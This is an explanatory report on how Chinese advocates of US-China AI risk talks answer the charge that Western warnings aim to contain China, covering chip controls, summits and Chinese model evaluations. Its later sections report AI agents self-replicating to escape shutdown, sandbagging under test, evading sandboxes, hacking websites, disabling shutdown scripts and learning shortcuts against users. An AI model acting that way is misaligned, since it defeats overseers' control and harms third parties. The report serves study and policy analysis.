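# How Chinese advocates of AI risk talks answer the charge that Western warnings are a way to contain China

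## The people, the policies and the talks behind the dispute

The containment charge is the claim that Western governments and companies warn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and base safety demands on those warnings, in order to slow China's development. Many Chinese commentators make this charge, and they commonly describe the warnings and American limits on chip sales to China as serving the same purpose. Other Chinese scholars, scientists and former officials favour talks with the United States on AI risk, and have to explain to readers at home why China should discuss the danger with the government that restricts its access to chips.

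The dispute gained a practical focus in 2026, when AI came up at meetings between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example from the spring of 2026 is Mythos, which the American company Anthropic kept from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm, for instance through an attack on power grids or a biological weapon designed with a model's help. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humans go extinct or permanently lose control of AI.

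Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the American company OpenAI acknowledged a related but milder problem in 2026. Its agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Such incidents do not meet the definition of loss of control as long as the developer can still shut the agents down.

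Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for safety (against accidents) and security (against enemies or disorder). It appears in both the ordinary term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, and the term for national security, 国家安全, which is Washington's stated reason for its chip controls. An English speaker's offer to discuss safety but not security therefore needs further explanation in Chinese, and a suspicious reader may take it as a proposal to treat China's AI industry as a matter of American national security. English translations can hide one of the word's two meanings. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls in Shenzhen for the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. The original word is presumably *anquan*, so the phrase could cover a hostile cyberattack as well as a malfunction.

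### American chip controls in late 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, or government limits on selling goods abroad, to require licences for the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models, so the controls directly affect what Chinese companies can build. In November 2026 the best American chip that China could buy was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product that American officials license case by case. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The newest restriction, an interim Commerce Department rule of 16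 November, covers remote access, which means renting computing power in a foreign data centre instead of buying the chips. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it.

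### The proponents

The names that recur in the debate belong to a small number of institutions, most of them in Beijing:

- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, now at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) of Tsinghua University
- Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS
- Sun Chenghao, senior fellow at CISS
- Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance
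- Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai
- Liu Chong, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security
- Zhao Hai, who directs the international politics programme of the National Institute for Global Strategy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS)
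- Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance and publishes an English newsletter on both

None of these people speaks for the government, though several work in bodies close to it. Some also take part in Track II dialogues, in which scholars, former officials and other private individuals from two countries meet without authority to bind their governments. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai asked the two governments to revive official talks, known as Track I. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risk at the Munich Security Conference a month later.

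Chinese advocates of talks mostly want modest things from them. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises what several of them published around the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework of cooperation unrealistic and proposed narrow work where interests overlap, such as joint or parallel exercises and technical exchanges on how to evaluate models. Sun Chenghao wanted to build on an existing understanding about nuclear weapons, first by bringing in other nuclear powers and then by working out detailed controls. Cai Cuihong said exchange had to be mutual, keep to high-risk matters and leave room for the countries of the Global South. In these summaries, none of the three asks China to slow its own development. Supporting talks is therefore different from supporting pacing, which means deliberately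 slowing frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up.

Readers who cannot read Chinese depend heavily on summaries like these, and Concordia AI, which chooses and translates them, is a party to the debate. The article notes that the experts' views are not official policy but says they help shape the domestic debate. That claim is plausible, but an organisation in Concordia's position also has reason to believe it.

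### Official contacts since 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side also protested against American technology restrictions. That November, Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI, in its newsletter, treats the agreement as a product of the Geneva talks. The two sides did not formally discuss AI risk again until 2026.

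China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed, during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

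Sun Chenghao advised in May that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings, to improve the atmosphere for AI talks. They did nearly the opposite, placing the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations, with Bessent on the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng on the Chinese. The Treasury and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the chip rule of 16 November, as Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese reader can easily suspect that risk talks and chip controls belong to one policy, because the same department and secretary are in charge of both. The overlap proves nothing about motive, though, since Bessent leads on most of Washington's business with Beijing.

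Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the most definite outcome so far. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin of the Chinese state news agency, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House account is the same in substance, but its wording differs from the Chinese text, which uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House account uses "super intelligence" throughout, Trump's preferred name for the technology, and claims that both sides agreed to use that term.

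Much remained unsettled after Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* relayed an exchange on 8 October in which a reporter asked when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, referred the question to the responsible department. The commerce ministry had already counted the September trade talks as the first dialogue, so the reporter's question shows how unsettled the arrangement was.

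Bessent raised expectations before the Shenzhen meeting by announcing that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes and that no major military operation should go ahead without a person involved.

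The military rule Bessent described goes well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, if both governments hold to it. Both sides have made statements on the general principle of human control, but the only evidence for the military rule is Bessent's word. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and the Czech site Centrum.cz reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. Bessent also did not explain whether a human would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole.

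It is uncertain whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The only exact date comes from a Taiwanese outlet, UDN, whose *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November. Its details call for some caution, because it placed the agreed deadline in the fourth quarter of the year, while both governments had named November. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month. In early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Neither government is known to have reported a session on the 27th. Officials may have met without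 announcing it, but a meeting that produced results would probably have left clearer evidence. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Direct and implied replies

Only some of the arguments that proponents make for talks answer the containment charge. In a direct reply, the speaker acknowledges that people see American warnings as a way to hold China back, and gives a reason to think otherwise or a reason to talk regardless. An implied reply is an argument for talks that does not mention the charge but that a reader could use against it.

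In May 2026, Xiao Qian argued that the most pressing risks cross borders, that AI gives non-state actors the means to attack, and that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Her argument implies a reply to the containment charge, because if she is right, China has reason to talk whatever Washington's motives are. But in the newsletter's summary she does not discuss those motives. Sun Chenghao's advice to keep chips in separate meetings avoids the suspicion without answering it.

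Cai Cuihong comes closer to answering the charge. She wrote that China would not accept a passive place in compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and she warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. People who make the containment charge share this fear. But she discusses the terms of cooperation without saying whether the warnings are sincere, so her answer also counts as implied.

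Counting every argument for talks as an answer to the charge would overstate how well it has been answered. But a scholar who does not mention the charge may still have an answer to it, since there can be good reasons not to repeat a popular accusation in print, even to rebut it. Listeners in Munich or Davos seldom suspect that warnings about AI are a plot against China, so advocates are more likely to reply directly when writing in Chinese for readers who do.

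## What the containment charge says

Commentators who make the containment charge disagree about whether the risk is real. Some say American companies and officials have invented or inflated it. Others accept that it may be real but say Americans use warnings about it to push for limits on China's AI industry.

These versions need different answers. Evidence that models can do serious harm, such as test results from a Chinese laboratory, counts against version A. It doesn't weaken version B and may strengthen it, because a real danger gives Washington more leverage than a fictional one. Someone who holds version B needs evidence about whether American companies would accept the same limits, who would write the rules and who would check compliance. That evidence wouldn't persuade someone who holds version A, because even fair limits are a waste if the danger is imaginary.

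### Invented risk and exploited risk

Version A appears in online discussion among Chinese engineers. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote a viral blog post attacking Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that readers on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two platforms popular with Chinese technologists, mostly sided with him, and that some dismissed the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as stale alarmism. Liu himself does not hold version A. He expects AI to match his specialist programming within about a year, and he fears that a few companies will keep the strongest systems for themselves.

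Other writers suspect a commercial motive. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, examines a report in which Anthropic called on laboratories worldwide to slow or pause frontier development. It points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before it published the report on 4 June. In *Anthropic上市*, published in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, 白 and 石 borrow the phrase "doomsday marketing" from the American scholar Cal Newport. In their view, a warning that a technology could destroy the world also makes the technology look too powerful for investors to miss.

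This gives Anthropic a reason to exaggerate, but it does not show that the warnings are false, and wanting to sell shares is different from wanting to contain China. The warnings may also have lost the company business. The Fudan centre's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring the ban on itself. If they are right, the episode weakens version A, because a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to issue warnings that shut it out of foreign markets. It also supports version B, because the warnings would have led to a restriction on foreigners.

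Version B is closer to what Chinese officials and scholars close to them say. Xi Jinping said in July that the world must keep AI under human control, and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Li Yan, who directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, makes a similar argument in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*. Li names loss of control and cyberattacks by AI agents among the risks and thinks a single country has almost no room for error, but also warns governments against turning safety standards into weapons. On the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, described Beijing as taking the risk seriously but refusing to accept that China's own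 progress is the problem.

### Yuyuan Tantian's warning

The most detailed Chinese statement of version B is a WeChat post titled *Anthropic得了美国病*, roughly "Anthropic has caught the American disease". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published it on 30 August 2026, a few weeks before the first official AI dialogue of Trump's second term. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) is a partial English version with the same date, edited by the newsletter Sinocism.

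Foreign readers mostly know the account's warning second-hand. In a column carried by The Korea Times, Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Yuyuan Tantian had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. She did not name the post, but the August one matches her description, and its date fits. However, that post never uses the usual Chinese word for containment, 遏制. It argues that the American side wants to make its "safety boundary" the global default, and that the "controls" it proposes amount to asking China to accept an order that American companies help to define. The post does accuse the United States of sliding into "blockade" (封锁) when it labels cheaper and more open Chinese models a security threat.

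Yuyuan Tantian's post starts with Anthropic's products. China's industry ministry had accused Claude Code, the company's programming tool, of sending users' location and identity data abroad without consent. The post added complaints from developers and pointed to a setting that lets the program act without asking permission. The setting is weaker evidence, because users have to turn it on themselves and its name begins with the word "dangerously". The post then turns to politics. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and gave $40 million to a group concerned with regulating AI risk. Yuyuan Tantian argues that Anthropic helps shape the rules it is subject to, so it can help decide that its competitors are unsafe.

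The writers set two conditions for serious talks. Both sides must agree on a scientific way to tell real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington must show that the rules bind American companies by investigating those companies and subjecting them to third-party audits. The writers also conceded that the two countries can jointly test and restrict capabilities that could do serious damage, which is incompatible with version A.

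A month later, after Xi's visit to Washington, Yuyuan Tantian was friendlier. Its *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), published on 1 October, recommended cooperation on "low-hanging fruit" such as the incident channel and keeping AI out of terrorists' hands. Xiao Qian told the account that both were in China's interest. Yuyuan Tantian still asked who would make the rules, and predicted that standards written under American leadership without Chinese participation would not easily win acceptance. The harsher August post may have been partly a bargaining position before the talks, though a state-affiliated account would probably have changed its tone after a summit anyway.

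### Geneva, May 2024

The dispute over motives was already visible when the US and Chinese governments first met on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting was closed, and most of the public record comes from what each government released the next day. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the US National Security Council called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said American envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. China said it had rebuked Washington over its restrictions and pressure on China in AI.

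The participants came with different purposes. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Chinese account by a participant in Track II talks, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs in May 2026, similarly reports that some Americans complained in private that the Chinese delegation leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously engage with frontier risks.

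The official list of agencies complicates this picture a little. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account that the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator also attended, though their officials may not have been specialists in frontier AI. The list also includes the US Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls.

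The Geneva meeting gave each side reason to suspect the other of using safety talks for something else. The Americans, whose government was restricting China's access to chips, accused China of misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about export controls in a meeting the Americans had planned as a discussion of catastrophic risk. Later that year the United States convened a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, as Geopolitechs recalls. In August 2024, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up in geopolitical competition.

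### Guardrails when the lead is small

Geopolitechs has the fullest list of reasons for Chinese suspicion. It attributes them to unnamed "Chinese experts" and "observers", so readers can't tell how many people share each one.

One ground for the charge is a pattern that some observers see in American history. They say Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others when its lead in a technology is small, and relies more on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. Washington's proposal for talks in the spring of 2026 seems to fit this pattern. It came after an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reportedly found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI estimated an average Chinese lag of about seven months.

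The narrow gap and the proposal are both documented, but linking them requires an inference about motive. Geopolitechs suggests a plausible motive. If the American government began to review the most powerful models before release, American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up faster, so Washington would want China to adopt similar checks. That motive is selfish, but it is a reason to seek equal restraint, which falls short of containing China.

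Earlier events don't fit the pattern well. Studies generally find the gap narrowing, so the American lead was presumably larger in May 2024, when Washington sent technical experts to Geneva. From 2025 Chinese and American models repeatedly traded places at the top of the rankings, but the new Trump administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue for most of a year. Semafor reported that Bessent called America "the undisputed leader" in May 2026 while announcing plans for talks, though an American official has reason to say that at home however large the lead is. A change of president and the alarm over Mythos explain the timing at least as well as the size of the lead does.

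### Chip controls beside safety proposals

Many Chinese policy analysts have said, either in public or to the Track II participant behind Geopolitechs, that they cannot trust safety proposals from a government that keeps tightening limits on hardware. Safety talks and hardware limits have coincided from Geneva to the Shenzhen meeting, when a chip rule took effect the same day, and companies have added to the pattern. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper advising Washington to do more to slow China's AI development, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules.

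Commercial complaints have also entered the safety agenda. Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* cites an anonymous source who said before the dialogue that Washington wanted to raise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American officials accuse Chinese companies of using it to copy American models. There may be a safety argument for discussing distillation, since copying can spread dangerous capabilities, but a Chinese negotiator can reasonably see the issue as an American trade grievance.

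The coincidence does not establish that the warnings exist to serve the chip controls. The controls are older than ChatGPT, which made frontier AI a public concern, so Washington did not need warnings about loss of control to restrict chips. Washington's refusal to trade "chips for safety" is harder to interpret. Under such a deal, the United States would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer writes that the deal was rejected in 2024, and he wants it rejected again. A defender of American policy can say that the refusal keeps safety and chips separate. A Chinese critic can answer that China would then accept new limits and still have no access to the best chips.

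### An unregulated American race

Some Chinese experts ask why the United States should lead the conversation on AI safety when it has no federal AI law and China already has fairly extensive rules. Others argue that if Washington were really worried, it would strengthen governance at home before asking anything of China. Proponents of talks partly agree. Xiao Qian wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (CISS, May 2026) that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions.

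The facts mostly support the complaint. In June 2026 Trump set up cybersecurity reviews for frontier models before release, but they were voluntary, and by September the government had not published the criteria, according to Reuters. Yuyuan Tantian noted that earlier drafts of the order would have given the government 90 days of access before a release and that the final version cut this to 30. When Trump was asked in September whether AI development should slow down or face tighter rules, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

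American experts in Track II meetings usually answer that the lack of a single federal law does not mean a lack of regulation. They cite California's law on frontier models, SB 53, and the existing powers of the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. Washington has also used export controls to restrain its own companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a de facto licensing system in which American authorities decide whether a model goes to the public, to approved users or to nobody. This undercuts the claim that American companies race without limits, but it will reassure few people in China because the controls were partly meant to keep American models away from Chinese users.

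China's own record is mixed too. In September it signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 agreement promoted by Washington that discourages new AI-specific regulation. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's binding rules require security assessments and filings for many public AI services, but the national framework that covers risks such as models deceiving their evaluators is only guidance.

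The larger weakness in the charge is that inconsistency does not prove bad faith. The Americans who warn most loudly about catastrophic risk are generally not the ones who set policy. Trump dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces" whose scenarios would not happen. If his administration planned to hold China back by frightening people about AI, it would be odd for him to ridicule the warnings. Officials such as Bessent, who do make safety proposals to China, could still be acting in bad faith, but Trump's remark makes a coordinated American strategy less likely.

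### Who gains from a freeze

Chinese state media objected in September that a slowdown would preserve American dominance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called the appeals of Amodei and other American executives a "coordinated play" to preserve that dominance. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国* reports that Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 19 September that the executives wanted to slow only those catching up, while they themselves collected data and defined the rules faster.

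Whether a freeze on AI development favours the leading country depends on its design. Suppose the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one and the gap is closing. If both countries stop development on the same day, the Americans keep their lead and China loses the chance to catch up. But if both agree not to exceed a fixed level of capability, American developers reach the ceiling first and have to wait while Chinese developers catch up. The objection that a freeze preserves the American lead is therefore right about a simultaneous stop but wrong about a common ceiling. It becomes a claim about motive only when a critic adds that Americans chose the design for its effect on China. Evidence that Americans would accept a ceiling that binds their own companies first would count strongly against that claim.

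### Spying and broken promises

Some Chinese experts worry that the United States could use joint testing to gather intelligence. To check a frontier model thoroughly, an inspector may need white-box access, meaning access to its weights, code or training data. Such access could expose industrial secrets or sensitive government data, and Geopolitechs expects that Beijing would treat deep white-box inspection as crossing a red line. Black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, reveals less but makes promises harder to verify.

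There is some evidence that Americans value talks for what they can learn. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued in July that AI safety talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In its September post, Yuyuan Tantian cited a report in which Anthropic said it had passed technical indicators to intelligence agencies after accusing Chinese companies of distillation. Neither example shows anyone spying through a joint test, and learning about a rival's fears is an ordinary purpose of diplomacy. Americans also worry about what China could learn. Singer wants strict limits on what the United States shares, so that talks do not reveal trade secrets or national security information.

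The remaining ground is that many Chinese observers doubt American promises will last. They think Congress or a later administration could abandon a deal after China had made real concessions, and then use the deal's arrangements to portray China as "non-transparent" or "non-compliant". Nobody can document this prediction in advance, but the Trump administration's neglect of the Geneva channel makes it credible.

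The November 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons seems to have survived the change of president, which is slight evidence that Washington would keep to a deal. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is accurate, Trump has also extended the principle to other military decisions. But that understanding did not require China to accept inspections or give up any commercial model. A deal on frontier AI could require both, and China would have more to lose if Washington later withdrew. China could fear abandonment even without suspecting bad faith, because an American negotiator who is sincere about the risk still cannot bind the next president.

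## The reply that Chinese evidence shows the risk too

Several groups in China have tested the models themselves and found some of what the Americans describe. If American companies had invented the danger, these researchers should not have been able to find it. Advocates of talks can therefore use the results against version A of the containment charge, the claim that Americans have made up or inflated the risk.

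A speaker's motives matter when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. A company with shares to sell might warn of a risk even if the risk weren't real. Anthropic's warning is evidence of a risk only to the extent that Anthropic would be more likely to give it if the risk were real. If Anthropic would warn either way, the warning shouldn't change the listener's opinion, but suspicion about its motives is no reason to think the models are harmless. A test result is different because other people can repeat the test. If a laboratory in Shanghai runs a model and the model copies itself to new servers, Anthropic's reasons for worrying about such things no longer matter.

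This reply is mostly implicit, since a laboratory can publish test results without mentioning the accusation. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, came close to making it openly in September 2026, while Chinese state media were attacking American appeals for a slowdown. He told CNA that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a test, because experts can agree after reading the same papers.

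### Tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory

The most substantial Chinese results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of risk. Eight were from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest were from American companies and France's Mistral.

The laboratory sorts models into three zones by risk. A red line marks the level of risk that the laboratory considers intolerable, and developers should suspend work on a model that crosses this line or stop deploying the model. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model beyond it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and can be used normally with routine monitoring. The researchers place the lines by considering where people would use a model, who or what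 might cause harm with it, and which capabilities the harm would require.

No model crossed a red line in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same laboratory, added 13 newer models, again eight of them Chinese, and re-examined five of the seven areas.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
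| Cyberattack | No model past the yellow line | 17 more complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical harm | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models are markedly more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | A small share of bad training data spreads dishonesty |
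| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line | Agents that learn from experience pick up unsafe shortcuts |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | A test in which a process keeps shutting the agent down |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | Not updated |

The significance of the new self-replication test depends heavily on interpretation. The researchers told an AI agent that its primary mission was to keep its own service running on a cluster of servers. An automatic process kept removing copies of that service, including any the agent added to the original deployment, so the agent could succeed only by creating a separate deployment that the process would not affect.

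The researchers ran this test on 21 configurations of the 2025 models. Eighteen launched at least one new copy in some runs, but only seven ever completed the move. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, completed it in 70 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B launched copies in 80 per cent of runs but never completed the move, because it kept adding them to the deployment that was under attack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overshot most, but completed the move in only 20 per cent of runs.

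Liu and colleagues describe a successful move as an escape from a threat to the agent's existence. A sceptic could say the agent was just doing its job, since its instructions demanded uninterrupted service and the new copy stayed inside the same cluster. The results show that ordinary models from 2025 could copy themselves when nobody had explicitly asked them to, but not that a model wants to survive.

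The result on deception is harder to dismiss. When flawed examples made up as little as 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data, the model became dishonest in unrelated subjects too. In another set of tests, agents that built up a memory of past tasks learned shortcuts that improved their scores but went against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. Written reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

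The team also published an unexpected result. It let agents rewrite their own configuration files after reading Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, and then attacked four open-weight models with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often with the rewritten files than with the originals, by between 3 and 20 percentage points. The researchers caution that this may not generalise, because they suspect that people had steered the forum towards talk of security. It is harder to accuse a laboratory of looking for alarming results when it publishes a reassuring one and explains its limits.

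The main weakness of both editions is their age. The second closed its evaluations on 31 January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so neither covers the models that worried governments later that year. A later incident suggests that Chinese models can behave in similar ways. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. A determined sceptic could still dismiss this incident because the tester was Western.

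### Papers, developers and risk indices

Concordia AI has tried to measure how much safety research China produces. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half-year, and traced a substantial share of them to 11 research groups. Concordia later found that the monthly number of such papers rose by about 60 per cent from June 2025 to April 2026. It also found that five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with at least one release.

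The first figure depends on which papers Concordia classes as frontier safety, and the second uses a lenient standard. A developer could apparently pass by publishing results for one model, and half of the ten still did not. The paper count is also poor evidence of danger, because it includes papers that find a model safe as well as papers that find one dangerous. Still, the growth in papers makes it harder to claim that only Americans take the subject seriously.

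Concordia's own tests measure the danger more directly. Its monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for risks of cyberattack, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That rise may reflect changes in the tests rather than in the models, because Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July.

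State-linked bodies have begun testing too. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of the same newsletter, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. These bodies have no evident interest in helping Washington slow China down, so their findings are useful evidence against version A, even though foreign readers usually learn of their work through Concordia.

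### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Chinese standards officials have also described much of the danger in writing. On 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, the Chinese government released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator.

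The preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems and so speed up their own progress. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Earlier editions treated loss of control as a future problem. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 edition declined to rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

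The drafters are more concrete about deception. They warn that a model trying to complete a task may obtain system permissions without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. A box in the text gives three examples:

- models that changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could go on working
- models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done
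- models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores

TC260 attributes the examples to "industry reports" (业界相关报道) and names neither the models nor the companies. The third example closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so part of this evidence probably came from the United States. That makes the framework weak as independent evidence. But a company's admission that its own agents broke into other people's systems deserves more trust than its warnings about future models, because the admission damages the company. Hugging Face also investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

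The same drafters list export controls among the risks to AI. In a passage on supply chains, they accuse unnamed countries of using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to development. Officials who see American policy that way have little reason to take American warnings on trust, yet they listed loss of control as a risk too. They may have had their own reason, since a regulator gains authority when there is a danger to manage. Even so, the framework shows that someone can resent the chip controls and also believe in the risk.

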